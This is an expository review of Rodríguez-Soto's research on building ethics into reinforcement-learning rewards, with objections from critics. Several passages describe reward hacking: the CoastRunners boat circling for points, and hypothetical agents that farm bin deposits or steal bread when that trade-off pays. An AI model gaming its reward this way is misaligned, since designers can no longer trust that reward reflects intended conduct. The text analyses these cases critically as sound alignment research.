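# Manel Rodríguez-Soto on value alignment through reward design, and his critics

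## Reinforcement learning and the case for changing the environment

Manel Rodríguez-Soto is a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (IIIA-CSIC) in Bellaterra, near Barcelona. He works on value alignment, the problem of guaranteeing that artificial agents act in accordance with human values. His doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment* (2023), argues for designing the rewards in a learning agent's environment so that ethical behaviour earns the most reward, without modifying the agent itself. The thesis collects papers he wrote with others, chiefly his supervisors Maite López-Sánchez and Juan A. Rodríguez-Aguilar.

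### Learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine, or agent, acts on its surroundings, receives a number as feedback, and over many attempts learns which actions bring the highest total. Programs trained this way have beaten the best human players at Go. Rodríguez-Soto thinks the method suits value alignment because ethical conduct also consists of many decisions in a row, and an agent has to consider the ethical consequences of each one.

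His usual example is the Public Civility Game. Two agents travel along a narrow path to their own destinations, and a piece of garbage blocks one of them. That agent can throw the garbage out of the way at once, which may hurt the other agent. It can wait until the other agent is no longer nearby, then push the garbage gently aside. Or it can take the garbage to the nearest bin, which takes time. The moral value at stake is civility, by which throwing the garbage is bad, pushing it aside is neutral and taking it to the bin is good.

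The game is small enough to illustrate all the basic terms. *A Structural Solution to Sequential Moral Dilemmas* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2020) sets it on a grid of cells. A *state* is a full description of the situation, here the positions of both agents and the garbage. An *action* is anything an agent can do in one tick of time: step forward, left or right, or push the garbage forward, left or right. After each action the environment moves to a new state and returns a *reward*. In this version an agent gains 20 points on reaching its destination, loses 1 point for every tick it spends anywhere else, and loses another 3 if the garbage hits it. These points make up the individual reward, written R0, which covers only the agent's original task and includes no penalty for hitting somebody else with garbage.

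A *policy* is a rule saying what the agent does in each state. To compare policies, one adds up the rewards that each can expect to collect, counting later rewards for less:

V(s) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

Here s is the starting state, R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards at successive ticks, E is the average over chance events, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. In the 2020 experiments, γ is 0.7, so a reward that comes one tick later counts for 70 per cent as much. The *optimal policy* is the one with the highest V. The standard model of such an environment is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and a reward function, or a Markov game if several agents learn at once. If R0 is its only reward, an agent that finds garbage in front of it does best to shove the garbage away and keep walking.

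### Changing the agent or changing its surroundings

To make civility count, a designer first adds a second reward, the ethical reward Rv, which is positive for taking garbage to the bin and negative for throwing it. Having two rewards at every step makes the environment a multi-objective Markov decision process, and the designer needs a way to settle how much each reward counts. In what Rodríguez-Soto calls the agent-centric approach, the designer keeps the rewards separate and develops a more sophisticated learning algorithm to weigh them. In his own environment-designer approach, the designer merges them into one reward before the agent starts learning.

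Rodríguez-Soto gives three reasons for merging them:

- An agent with a single reward can use the simplest algorithms in the field, whereas two separate rewards call for more complex ones.
- The agent need not be willing to heed ethical rewards. A learner that receives Rv separately can give it no weight at all, and a learner that receives only the sum has no such option.
- The designer need not control how the agent learns, which matters when the agent belongs to a third party.

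Adding ethical rewards is common practice. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, a systematic review by Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), lists 22 papers that modify the reward function and eight that modify the policy function. Rodríguez-Soto also describes ethical incentives as the standard approach, but he objects that earlier researchers had to train the agent and watch it before they knew whether it would behave ethically. He wants a proof, in advance, that every optimal policy in the modified environment is ethical.

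The demand for proof limits which learning algorithms Rodríguez-Soto can use. A theorem about optimal policies predicts what an agent will do only if the agent's algorithm reliably finds an optimal policy. Proofs of this convergence exist for tabular algorithms, which keep a separate entry for each state and action. Rodríguez-Soto reports that no algorithm had such a proof in deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table with a neural network. He therefore confines the thesis to tabular methods, and the agent may use any of them that converges to an optimal policy.

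### Mechanism design and social dilemmas

Rodríguez-Soto takes his approach from two older bodies of work. One is mechanism design, a branch of economics that treats participants' preferences as fixed and designs the rules under which they interact. In one type of sealed-bid auction, for example, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidders gain nothing by misstating what the item is worth to them, so they bid honestly even though the auctioneer hasn't changed their preferences. Rodríguez-Soto likewise treats preferences as fixed and incentives as something the designer can change.

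His method is closer to policy teaching than to the auction. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, studied an outside party who adds rewards to the states of a Markov decision process to steer an agent it cannot command. Zhang, Chen and Parkes later generalised the idea in *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent* and distinguished it from mechanism design. In mechanism design, they explain, a central party elicits private information from the participants and makes the decision itself, whereas in environment design the agent acts for itself and the designer infers its preferences by watching it. The walkers in the Public Civility Game submit no bids and choose their own actions, so by this division the game is a case of environment design.

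The other source is the study of social dilemmas, situations in which everyone ends up worse off because each person pursues their own interest. Rodríguez-Soto and colleagues adopt the sociologist Peter Kollock's three groups of remedies. Motivational solutions assume that people are not completely selfish, strategic solutions assume that they are, and structural solutions change the rules of the game. A fine for overgrazing a common pasture is a structural solution. It makes overgrazing unprofitable, so the herders stop even if they remain just as selfish.

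### The hand-made environment of 2020

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues made one such environment by hand before there was any algorithm for designing them. They started from what they call a sequential moral dilemma, a Markov game in which agents can act ethically, but those who follow only their own rewards can reach a Nash equilibrium where they act unethically. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent gains by changing its policy alone.

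The Public Civility Game fits the definition. Under R0 alone, averaged over the places where the garbage may start, the expected return is 5.30 for each agent if both are civil and 5.45 if both are uncivil. If only one is civil, it gets 4.37 and the other gets 6.38. An agent therefore gets a higher expected return by being uncivil, whatever the other agent does.

These figures also show where the comparison with social dilemmas fails. In the classic dilemma both parties would be better off if both cooperated, but here both would be slightly worse off, at 5.30 against 5.45. Herders who accept a fine for overgrazing get a better pasture, which is worth more to them than what they gave up. The walkers also benefit from each other's civility, since a civil agent can expect 5.30 beside a civil neighbour and only 4.37 beside an uncivil one, but this doesn't quite make up for what they lose by being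 civil themselves. The designer still imposes civility, partly to keep the street clean, a goal that is not part of either agent's R0.

The remedy was to give each agent the reward R0 + Rv. The ethical part, Rv, took 10 points from an agent that threw garbage at a neighbour and gave 10 points to one that put garbage in the bin. Rodríguez-Soto and his colleagues chose these amounts to meet a deliberately demanding test, that an ethical agent in its worst case must do better than an unethical agent in its best case. Before the change, the ethical agent's worst case scored 4.37 and the unethical agent's best case scored 6.38. Infinitely many other amounts would also have passed the test. In later papers they compute a weight for Rv instead of choosing amounts by hand.

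The agents then learned by Q-learning, a tabular algorithm that repeatedly updates its estimate of the long-term reward for each action in each state. The experiment compared three sets of rewards, with 300 runs of each and 4,000 episodes of training and testing per run.

| Rewards in force | Ticks to reach the destination | Episodes in which an agent is hurt | Garbage ends at the side | Garbage ends in the bin |
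|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 alone | 3.68 | 63% | 13% | 13% |
| R0 and the penalty | 4.05 | 0% | 45% | 45% |
| R0, the penalty and the bonus | 4.08 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The penalty alone ended the violence. It also reduced the share of episodes in which garbage was left blocking the path from about three quarters to a tenth. In the other episodes, the garbage ended up in the bin as often as at the side. With the bonus added, the agents put every piece in the bin. The full ethical reward added 0.4 ticks to each agent's trip, which takes 3 ticks when nothing is in the way.

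Rodríguez-Soto asked whether a designer can build an ethical environment at all, and the result answers that question. But the experiment used a very small world, with one moral value and six possible starting places for the garbage. The same researchers also wrote R0 and Rv and chose the learning algorithm, so the experiment cannot show what would happen with an agent that belongs to someone else.

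### Who controls the reward

The claim about third parties holds only if a designer who has no say in how an agent learns still controls what the agent receives as reward. This objection comes from an analysis of Rodríguez-Soto's own premises, not from a published critic, although the work on policy teaching supplies several pieces of it.

The condition is less harmless than it looks. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) observe in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* that standard reinforcement learning assumes the environment provides the reward, so whoever designs the environment designs the reward too. In practice, the reward is a piece of code, and the agent's developer often writes it. Suppose a delivery company trains its robots in its own simulator. A city that objects to littering cannot edit the company's code to subtract 10 points for each throw. The city can fine the company,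 but robots that have finished learning will not respond to the fine unless the company writes it into their reward and trains them again.

A fine is also less exact than Rv. In the 2020 game, an agent receives the penalty every time it throws garbage at its neighbour. If inspectors catch one throw in ten, a fine of 10 points amounts to an expected penalty of 1 point per throw, so the city has to make the fine ten times larger to have the same effect as a 10-point penalty on every throw.

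Zhang and Parkes studied payments, which have different limits. Their outside party has a fixed budget and may not punish. They assume that the agent adds the offered reward to its own and plans for the total, just as an agent with R0 + Rv does. They found a more basic difficulty, that the outside party often does not know the agent's own reward, just as a shop that offers a discount does not know how much the customer cares about money. Their solution is to offer an incentive, observe the agent's response, rule out the reward functions that do not fit it, and try again.

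Rodríguez-Soto's method has no such step; his algorithm takes R0 as an input. His designer must know a stranger's preferences, though not control them, and must know them on the right scale. A penalty of 10 points that outweighs a gain of 2 will not outweigh a gain of 200. Setting the penalty very high to be safe still requires some upper limit on what the owner stands to gain, and a city or a regulator usually cannot levy fines of any size it likes.

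A shared training platform fits his description best. A firm would run a simulator, compute all the rewards itself, and let customers bring their own learning algorithms. It would then control the reward, know R0 and have no hand in the learning, as the argument requires. But a customer who dislikes the ethical reward and knows the formula could subtract Rv from each reward before passing it to the algorithm. Merging the rewards therefore keeps an agent from ignoring the ethical part, but an unwilling owner can still remove it.

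It is also doubtful whether changing an agent's rewards is any different from changing its goals. The two are different in people. Someone who stops littering for fear of a fine has not become tidy, and will litter again where there are no inspectors. The distinction is much harder to draw for a learning agent. Knoks and Slavkovik note that textbooks often present the user's goal as the agent's own, and they treat the reward function as the agent's self-interest for the sake of illustration. On that reading, R0 + Rv gives the agent new interests rather than adding an incentive to those it already has, and the statement that ethical behaviour is "in the agent's best interest" becomes true by redefinition. The wording of the 2020 paper also suggests a change of goals, since Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues describe the agents in their ethical scenario as having "internalised" civility. That sounds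 more like one of Kollock's motivational solutions than the structural solution of their title.

A Q-learning agent receives one number per step, with no record of which part came from the task and which from morality, so nothing inside it settles the question. A difference shows only if the rewards change later. If the designer removes Rv while the agent is still learning and exploring, it should drift back to throwing garbage, much like the person who feared the fine. If the designer stops the learning before removing Rv, the agent will keep taking garbage to the bin, much like a tidy person. The outcome depends on when learning stops, which the environment-designer approach does not specify.

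The distinction between changing the environment and changing the goal is meaningful when the agent, or its owner, had interests before the designer arrived. Zhang and colleagues had such cases in mind when they wrote of human agents with preferences of their own, and the delivery company is another. When one developer writes both R0 and Rv in the same file, the two phrases describe the same edit. The mathematics and the advantage of simple algorithms hold under either description. But people who train the agent themselves can most easily meet the method's conditions, and they were already free to change its algorithm.

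## Turning a moral value into a reward

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divides value alignment into a normative part, deciding which values or principles a machine should follow, and a technical part, encoding them so that the machine reliably acts on them. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, adopt this division and take up the technical part. They also follow Gabriel in describing values as "natural or non-natural facts about what is good or bad", so for them a value is more than a preference, and littering is bad even in a town where everyone prefers to litter.

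Gabriel, who works at the AI laboratory DeepMind, doubts that the two parts can be separated so easily. He calls the idea that engineers can solve the technical problem first and add whatever values they like afterwards the "simple thesis". A reinforcement learner maximises a total, and so does a utilitarian, which makes utilitarian principles comparatively easy to encode. A right rules out certain acts however much good they would do, and Gabriel thinks it may be hard to guarantee that a maximising agent will respect rights. The choice of method may therefore limit which values engineers can choose.

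Gabriel also gives moral facts less importance than the borrowed phrase suggests. He argues that, whether or not such facts exist, engineers can only align a machine with somebody's beliefs about them, and reasonable people disagree. Even someone who found the true moral theory could not expect to persuade everyone else, so building it into powerful machines would mean imposing it. Gabriel would rather look for principles that people with different moralities could accept as fair. These might be principles that already have support across cultures, as human rights do, principles that people would choose if they knew neither their place in society nor their own moral beliefs, or principles that people settle by voting and discussion.

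Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues leave this half of Gabriel's argument aside. Their algorithm takes the moral value as an input, and its guarantee covers any value a designer supplies, whether or not the people affected would accept it. They say they will focus on the technical challenge, but they later present their definition of a moral value as a way to tackle the ethical one. The later description is fair. The definition leaves open which values matter, but it answers the moral questions of what any value must consist of and how a broken norm compares with a good deed.

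### Writing values down instead of learning them

A designer could avoid defining values by letting the machine learn them from people. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers from a person's actions a reward function that would make those actions optimal. Rodríguez-Soto and colleagues argue against relying on this alone, because people's behaviour shows their habits, which may be unethical, and because the program has no explicit statement of the norms it has to follow.

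The second reason is similar to an argument Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz made in 2017, that inverse reinforcement learning cannot infer that certain norms bind the agent. Their example is a robot that has to buy something and should never steal it. Gabriel mentions a related difficulty, that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. If a thousand shoppers all pay, they may have a strict rule against theft or only a mild preference for paying. A robot that inferred the mild preference might steal when the price was high. Arnold and his co-authors proposed combining a learned reward with a separate, logical statement of the norms, whereas Rodríguez-Soto and colleagues put the norms into the reward.

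Writing values by hand has its own risk, misspecification, in which the reward fails to express the value its designer had in mind. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, include Rodríguez-Soto's work among the approaches that run this risk. Their own algorithms start from a list of named values and learn from demonstrations and comparisons what each value means in a given setting and how much weight each agent gives it. Keeping the values explicit answers one of the two complaints against learning. The other still applies, because a program that learns civility from people who litter will learn the wrong thing.

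### Norms, praise and their sum

In the 2022 definition, a moral value v consists of a finite set of norms, Nv, and an evaluation function, Ev. Each norm prohibits, permits or obliges an action. The evaluation function scores actions from −1, for those that strongly demote the value, to 1, for those that strongly promote it. To be consistent with the norms, it must give prohibited actions a negative score and obligatory ones a score of zero or more. For civility, a single norm prohibits hitting another agent with garbage, which scores −1, while taking the garbage to the bin scores 1.

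Reward specification turns each component into points:

- The *normative reward*, RN, subtracts 1 for every norm the agent breaks at a given step, either by doing something prohibited or by failing to do something obligatory that it could have done.
- The *evaluative reward*, RE, adds the action's score if the score is positive, and 0 otherwise.

The ethical reward for taking action a in state s is their sum:

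Rv(s, a) = RN(s, a) + RE(s, a)

In the civility game, the agent loses 1 point for hitting somebody, gains 1 for using the bin, and gets 0 for everything else. The designer later computes the ethical weight, which scales these points.

The reward includes RE to account for acts beyond duty. Rodríguez-Soto and colleagues explain that traditional moral theories sorted actions into the obligatory, the prohibited and the permitted. Since the late 1950s, philosophers have discussed a fourth kind, *supererogatory* acts such as charity, which are good but not required. Norms alone give an agent no reason to prefer such an act to a morally neutral one. In the 2020 experiment, for example, agents that received only the penalty had no reason to prefer the bin to the side of the path.

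The definition of ethical behaviour then removes part of this distinction, because an agent counts as ethical only if it complies with every norm and also acts in the most praiseworthy way. An agent that harms nobody and pushes the garbage gently aside fails this test, though it has done nothing wrong. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues cite the philosopher David Heyd's view that one can recommend such ideals but not strictly require them, yet their own definition requires them. The requirement is easier to defend for a machine than for a person. People don't have to be heroes, partly because heroism demands so much sacrifice, whereas a robot has no life of its own to give up, although its owner still has to put up with the delay.

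The formulas also lose some of the information in Ev. An act that is bad but permitted gets a reward of 0, the same as a neutral one, because Rodríguez-Soto and colleagues did not want to restrict the agent further. Breaking a norm always carries a penalty of 1, whether the act scores −0.1 or −1. If one norm prohibited killing and another prohibited littering, the two acts would carry the same penalty, unless the designer wrote several overlapping norms against killing.

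Ev also takes little account of context, although Rodríguez-Soto and colleagues stress that the same act can be blameworthy in one setting and not in another. It gives each action a single score, and the state affects only whether the action is available. This works in the civility game because "hit" already means throwing garbage at a spot where somebody is standing. The designer has put the context into the definition of the action, and would have to do the same for every other morally relevant circumstance.

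### What the soundness theorem assumes

Rodríguez-Soto and colleagues prove that this reward is sound, meaning that every policy optimal for Rv is ethical. Let VN and VE be a policy's expected discounted totals of RN and RE. An ethical policy has VN = 0, so it never breaks a norm, and it has the highest VE any policy can reach. Because VN cannot exceed 0, no policy can score more than the highest VE. If some policy achieves that score, any policy that falls short on either component scores less, so only ethical policies are optimal.

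The theorem therefore assumes that at least one ethical policy exists. In his thesis Rodríguez Soto calls this "a small formal assumption", and the 2022 paper compares it to the principle that ought implies can. The assumption is stronger than that principle because it requires a single policy that breaks no norm and also earns as much praise as any policy could, including policies that break norms.

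An example built from the formulas shows the gap, though no published critic seems to have pursued it. Suppose a robot serves the value of beneficence, with one norm against stealing and a score of 1 for each hungry person it feeds. It has no food but could steal a bag of bread. If it steals the bread and feeds two people, it earns −1 + 2 = 1. If it steals nothing and feeds nobody, it earns 0, so theft is the better policy. The robot can obey the norm by leaving the bread alone, but it can earn the most praise only by stealing. No policy therefore meets the definition, and the theorem does not apply.

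The robot needs two good deeds to profit from a theft, because one would only cancel the penalty. The deeds must also come soon after the theft. With the discount factor of 0.7 from the experiments, a theft followed by a good deed at each of the next two ticks is worth −1 + 0.7 + 0.49 = 0.19, which is still better than honesty. If both deeds come one tick later, the total falls to −0.17 and honesty is better, so whether the robot steals depends on how far it has to walk.

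The algorithm doesn't check the condition. It selects the policy with the highest VN + VE and treats it as the ethical one, so here it would design an environment that rewards theft. A designer could catch the problem by checking whether the selected policy's VN is 0. A more thorough fix would redefine an ethical policy as one that earns the most praise *among policies that break no norm*. The condition would then require only that the agent can keep all the norms. But RN and RE could no longer count equally, because the penalty for breaking a norm would have to outweigh any amount of praise. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues cite the ethics literature to support counting them equally, but they also call norms the minimum an agent should respect to live alongside people, which suggests that norms come first.

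The gap also affects which ethical theory the method follows. Rodríguez-Soto and colleagues wanted a definition compatible with virtue ethics, duty ethics and consequentialism. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues classify the result as welfarist utilitarianism, which treats values as different perspectives on how good an action is. The agent keeps every norm when an ethical policy exists, as a duty theorist would want, but otherwise it trades broken norms against good deeds, which is the threat to rights that Gabriel worried about.

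### Dilemmas and near misses

An ethical policy may also fail to exist because the norms contradict each other. Rodríguez-Soto and colleagues assume that there are no such dilemmas, in which every option breaks a norm of the same value. (The "sequential moral dilemmas" of 2020 are different.) They follow the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that a true dilemma has good arguments for every option, so a machine that chooses wrongly does no more harm than a person would.

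The formulas produce conflicts in ordinary choices as well as in the tragic ones Russell's argument covers. The agent loses 1 point at every step where it could perform an obligatory action but does something else. Since it performs only one action per step, it is bound to lose a point when two obligatory actions are available at once. A care robot with a duty to steady a falling patient and a duty to call a nurse would break a norm whichever it did first, though nobody would call that a dilemma. Its designer would have to merge the two duties into one action, or make the second available only after the first.

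A designer might also ask why the agent has to earn all of the ethical reward rather than, say, 95 per cent of it. Rodríguez-Soto and colleagues accept that their definition of ethical behaviour may seem too restrictive. They reply that the theoretical guarantees require it, and compare it with game theory's assumption that rational players always maximise their utility. The comparison explains why the strict definition is convenient, but it does not show that a slightly less praiseworthy agent is unethical.

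A better reason is that once a designer accepts less than the maximum, you can't tell from the total whether anyone got hurt. Suppose a street has twenty pieces of garbage and perfect conduct earns 20 points, ignoring discounting. One agent bins nineteen pieces and leaves the last at the side of the path, which is permitted. Another bins all twenty but first hits a passer-by with one of them. Both score 19, or 95 per cent of the maximum.

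### The reward as written

The soundness theorem connects the reward to the value as the designer wrote it down, but it cannot show that the designer wrote down what they meant. Gabriel describes *reward hacking* as an agent finding ingenious ways to earn its reward that differ from what its designers intended. In his example, which dates from 2016, an agent that had learned to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners went round in circles, which earned many points, and never finished the race.

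The objection applies to reward-based methods in general, and a small change to the civility game shows how it would affect this one. The agent gets 1 point from RE whenever it puts garbage in the bin. In the original game it can't take the garbage out again, so it can't exploit this reward. If it could, and no norm forbade it, the best policy for Rv would be to empty and refill the bin forever. At a discount factor of 0.7, a point every second tick adds up to 1.96, compared with 1 for a single deposit. This would be the ethical policy under the formal definition, because it breaks no norm and earns the most praise. The ethical weight would make this worse, because the algorithm sets it high enough that no reward in R0 could lead the agent to stop.

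A designer who considers emptying the bin bad cannot fix this with a negative score, because RE ignores negative scores. Somebody has to think of a new norm instead. An advantage of Rodríguez-Soto's method here is that the algorithm computes the value of the ethical policy before any agent starts learning, so a designer can inspect that policy and notice the loop. This is practical only in worlds small enough for a person to understand what the policy does.

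### The complaint from virtue ethics

In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (December 2025), Ghasemi and Crowley object to putting ethics into a reward. They argue that a single reward combines different moral considerations into one number, which hides the trade-offs between them and encourages agents to game that number. They would use multi-objective learning to keep the considerations separate, and judge agents by their *dispositions*, habits that last when incentives, partners or surroundings change. The paper does not cite Rodríguez-Soto, but his methods belong to the class it criticises.

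The charge of hidden trade-offs is only partly right. Rodríguez-Soto himself uses multi-objective methods at the design stage, so the designer sees the task and the value as separate quantities, even though the agent receives only their sum. The charge is stronger within Rv, because RN and RE share a scale only by definition. The bread thief example shows how this can hide a trade-off between them.

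Ghasemi and Crowley's complaint about dispositions applies in full. They propose testing an agent by reversing its incentives, and an agent whose civility comes from the reward Rv would fail the test if it were still learning. Rodríguez-Soto and colleagues hoped to accommodate virtue ethics, but they define a virtue as a character trait, while Nv and Ev concern only actions.

Ghasemi and Crowley offer a research agenda without experiments, and one of their remedies has the same difficulty. It gives the agent a template of virtuous behaviour and subtracts a weighted penalty for departing from it. The agent still maximises a single number, and the designer has to choose the weight and specify what counts as virtuous. They concede that a return to one reward may be unavoidable, in which case they would blame standard reinforcement learning itself.

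### Asking clinicians what the values mean

Rodríguez-Soto later worked with Osman and other colleagues on where a value's definition should come from. *Towards Value Awareness in the Medical Field* argues that software able to assess how well a medical decision agrees with human values could help staff decide when to follow a protocol and when to break it. Such software needs a precise definition of each value. In *User Study Design for Identifying the Semantics of Bioethical Principles*, they set out to find one for each of the four standard principles of medical ethics: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm), autonomy and justice.

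The researchers first spent several months talking with three doctors at Hospital del Mar in Barcelona. For beneficence and non-maleficence, the group chose to compare the patient's condition before and after treatment, using measures such as pain, frailty and independence in daily life. For autonomy, they agreed on three norms: staff must tell the patient the consequences of accepting or refusing treatment, unless the patient prefers not to know; they must respect the patient's wishes; and nobody may pressure the patient. They found no clear norms for justice, partly because judging whether one patient's treatment is fair means comparing it with what similar patients received.

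The discussions were slow and captured the views of only three people, so the researchers designed a questionnaire. They plan to start from 75 real cases, identify those in which values may conflict, and vary the details to produce about 150 synthetic cases. Ten doctors and nurses will first predict how a given treatment would change each patient's condition. Each of them will then judge 45 other cases, so that every case gets three opinions on whether the treatment promoted, demoted or did not affect each principle. A search program will look for the arithmetic formula that best fits the answers, with a penalty for complexity. The paper reports no findings.

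The plan is consistent with the 2022 objection to learning from behaviour, because it asks clinicians for moral judgements rather than simply recording what they do. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues still regard it as a form of value learning, and it does change what a value is. A formula fitted to ten people's answers describes what those people believe, and Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues hope to compare such formulas across hospitals, countries and cultures. This conception of value is much closer to Gabriel's position that machines can only follow beliefs about value than to the moral facts invoked in 2022.

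It also raises Gabriel's question of who gets to decide. The study asks doctors and nurses, but no patients, what autonomy means. The medical team also reports whether each patient was informed, listened to and free from pressure, so a formula for patient autonomy would depend entirely on reports from the staff whose conduct it is supposed to assess.

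## Weighting the ethical reward, and the comparison with hard constraints

Ethical embedding merges the individual and ethical rewards into a weighted sum:

R = R0 + w · Rv

The ethical weight is w. If it is too small, the agent earns the most reward by pursuing its task despite the ethical penalties.

In Rodríguez-Soto's simplest example, an agent earns 10 points for reaching its destination fast and 5 for reaching it slowly. Taking the garbage to the bin slows the agent down but earns 1 ethical point, while throwing it at a neighbour keeps the agent fast but loses 1. If ethical points are multiplied by a weight w, using the bin is the better choice when 5 + w > 10 − w, which is true for any w above 2.5.

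### Calculating the weight

Most environments allow far too many policies to compare one by one. The algorithm narrows them down in three steps:

1. It computes the convex hull, the set of policies that are optimal for at least one weight.
2. From the hull, it picks the policy with the most ethical reward and the one with the second most.
3. It calculates the weight at which the first policy overtakes the second, and chooses a weight just above it.

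A graph shows why two policies are enough. Each policy's total score, plotted against the weight, is a straight line that starts at the policy's task reward and has a slope equal to its ethical reward. The most ethical policy has the steepest line, so it eventually overtakes all the others. Every policy on the hull has the highest line at some weight, and the one with the second-steepest line is the last to be overtaken.

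The 2022 paper applies this to a version of the Public Civility Game in which only one agent learns and the other follows a fixed routine. The hull contains three policies. One throws the garbage away regardless of who is there, one merely avoids hitting the neighbour, and one always takes the garbage to the bin. The civil policy can expect 0.59 from its task and 0.24 from ethics, which is what one point is worth after four ticks at a discount factor of 0.7. The policy that merely avoids hitting anyone can expect 1.43 and 0.12. The civil policy is therefore better when

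0.59 + 0.24w > 1.43 + 0.12w

which gives w > 7. Rodríguez-Soto and his colleagues set the weight at 7.1. (Their paper also prints a weight of 0.71 and an ethical value of 2.4, which fit the same game with ethical rewards ten times larger.)

The designer first decides that ethics comes first, and the algorithm then calculates the weight needed to make the agent act accordingly. A weight of 7 therefore does not mean that civility is seven times as important as punctuality. If the designer had written every ethical reward ten times larger, the algorithm would have returned a tenth of the weight and the agent would have learned the same behaviour. If the agent had to give up a hundred times as much task reward to be civil, the weight would rise to match.

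### The guarantee and its margin

According to the 2022 completeness theorem, such a weight always exists under certain conditions, and the algorithm finds it. In the resulting environment, every optimal policy is *ethical-optimal*, meaning that it is ethical and collects as much task reward as any ethical policy can.

The proof compares the ethical-optimal policy with an unethical one that gets more reward from the task. The unethical policy scores higher when all the weight is on the task and lower when all of it is on ethics. The difference between their scores changes linearly as the weight shifts, so there is a single threshold above which the ethical policy always scores higher. A finite environment has a finite number of deterministic policies, so one of these thresholds is the largest, and any ethical weight above it works.

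The environment must therefore have finitely many states and actions. As before, an ethical policy must exist, and the agent's algorithm must find an optimal policy. Q-learning found one in the civility game, where the agent's returns settled at those of the civil policy in fewer than 1,500 episodes.

The algorithm looks for the smallest weight that works, so a learner that gets close to the optimum without reaching it may behave badly. This objection is drawn from the arithmetic, not from a published critic. In the thesis example, a weight of 2.6 gives the civil act 7.6 points and the uncivil one 7.4. In the civility game, a weight of 7.1 gives the civil policy about 2.29 and its closest rival on the hull about 2.28. An agent that settled for the rival would lose about half a per cent of its reward and fail to put some of the garbage in the bin.

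A larger weight would fix this, and the theorem also allows it. In the thesis example, a weight of 10 gives 15 points against 0. Rodríguez-Soto and his colleagues prefer the smallest weight because they want to change the original environment as little as possible, and they worry that an excessive weight would make agents disregard their own task. An optimal agent would not do this, since all ethical policies earn the same ethical reward and differ only in task reward. An imperfect learner might, because differences in task reward become small relative to the total. The designer has to choose which mistake is more acceptable, and a robot that wastes time after using the bin seems better than one that litters.

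The weight must also be large enough in every state, not only at the start. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, ran the algorithm on a simulated robot that delivers a package across a narrow bridge. The robot should avoid pushing people off the bridge and should rescue anyone who falls into the water. The algorithm returned a weight of 0.53 for the starting state alone and 3.56 for all states, because a robot about to reach its destination needs a much stronger incentive to turn back for a drowning person.

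### A chatbot that interrupts less

The last paper in Rodríguez-Soto's thesis, with Eric Roselló-Marín as first author, moves from the civility game to a chatbot that surveys people about a version of Pong while they play it. The chatbot has 12 questions, and at each step it can ask one or wait. Its individual reward is 1 point per valid answer. The moral value is respect, which the researchers define as not disturbing the player's engagement with the game.

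The chatbot loses 2 points if it asks while the player is engaged, if the answer is slow or invalid, or if it waits while the player is not engaged. It gains 1 ethical point for a quick, valid answer obtained without an interruption. The researchers estimated the transition probabilities from 500 games, found that the ethical weight had to exceed 0.49237, and set it at 0.5. After 1,000 episodes of Q-learning, the chatbot asked far fewer questions during play than one trained on the individual reward alone. It asked most of its questions in the menus between levels, and it also got valid answers to a higher share of its questions.

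The player, however, was a program. The researchers had set it to give more invalid answers during play than in the later menus, so the experiment shows that the chatbot found this pattern, not that people would feel respected. The higher share of valid answers is also less surprising because the ethical reward encourages them. The penalty for waiting benefits the survey more than the player, and the researchers include it because quiet moments "should not be wasted".

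Their settings also break a condition of the theorem, which no published critic seems to have raised. The simulated player never gives a valid answer in the opening menu, so the chatbot loses 2 points there whether it asks or waits. No policy can therefore comply with every norm, so no ethical policy exists under the strict definition. This did no harm here, but it means the experiment cannot confirm the theorem. The chosen weight of 0.5 is also less than 2 per cent above a bound that depends on estimated probabilities, so a small error in the estimates could mean that the true bound is above the weight.

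### Why not install the ethical policy directly?

To calculate the weight, a designer needs a complete model of the environment and has to work out the ethical policy in the process, so it would seem simpler to install that policy in the agent than to have the agent learn it. This objection, too, comes from the structure of the algorithm, not from the literature.

Rodríguez-Soto would answer that the agent may belong to somebody else. A designer who controls only the rewards cannot install a policy, but can make it the one that earns the most reward. This answer does not apply to the chatbot, because the researchers built it themselves. They could have computed its policy from their model of the game, and Q-learning mostly reproduced the result that calculation had already given. Learning could still have corrected errors in the model, but the weight on the ethical reward came from the same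 model.

The extension to several agents better supports the argument about third parties. In a paper that was under review when Rodríguez Soto finished his thesis, he and his supervisors designed an Ethical Gathering Game. Two agents collect apples on a small grid, and each needs 10 to survive. The better gatherer gets the apple whenever both reach for it. Agents can put apples into a shared donation box or take them out. The moral value is beneficence, so an agent gains ethical reward for donating apples it does not need and loses some for taking donations when it already has enough.

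The algorithm first finds each agent's ethical policy while holding the other's behaviour fixed. It then calculates the weight each agent would need if the other already behaved ethically, and gives both agents the larger weight. When the box could hold five apples, the weaker gatherer needed a weight of 2.6 and the stronger one 1.6, so both received 2.6.

The resulting guarantee is stronger than a Nash equilibrium, because ethical behaviour is each agent's best choice whatever the others do. It applies only to games in which each agent has one policy that is the most ethical against any behaviour by the others. The calculation also assumes that an agent needs the strongest incentive when everyone else is already behaving well. This is plausible if a few agents can do all the good required, as when one swimmer can save a drowning child. If a value requires everyone to act together, the calculated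 weight might be too small, although a larger one could still work.

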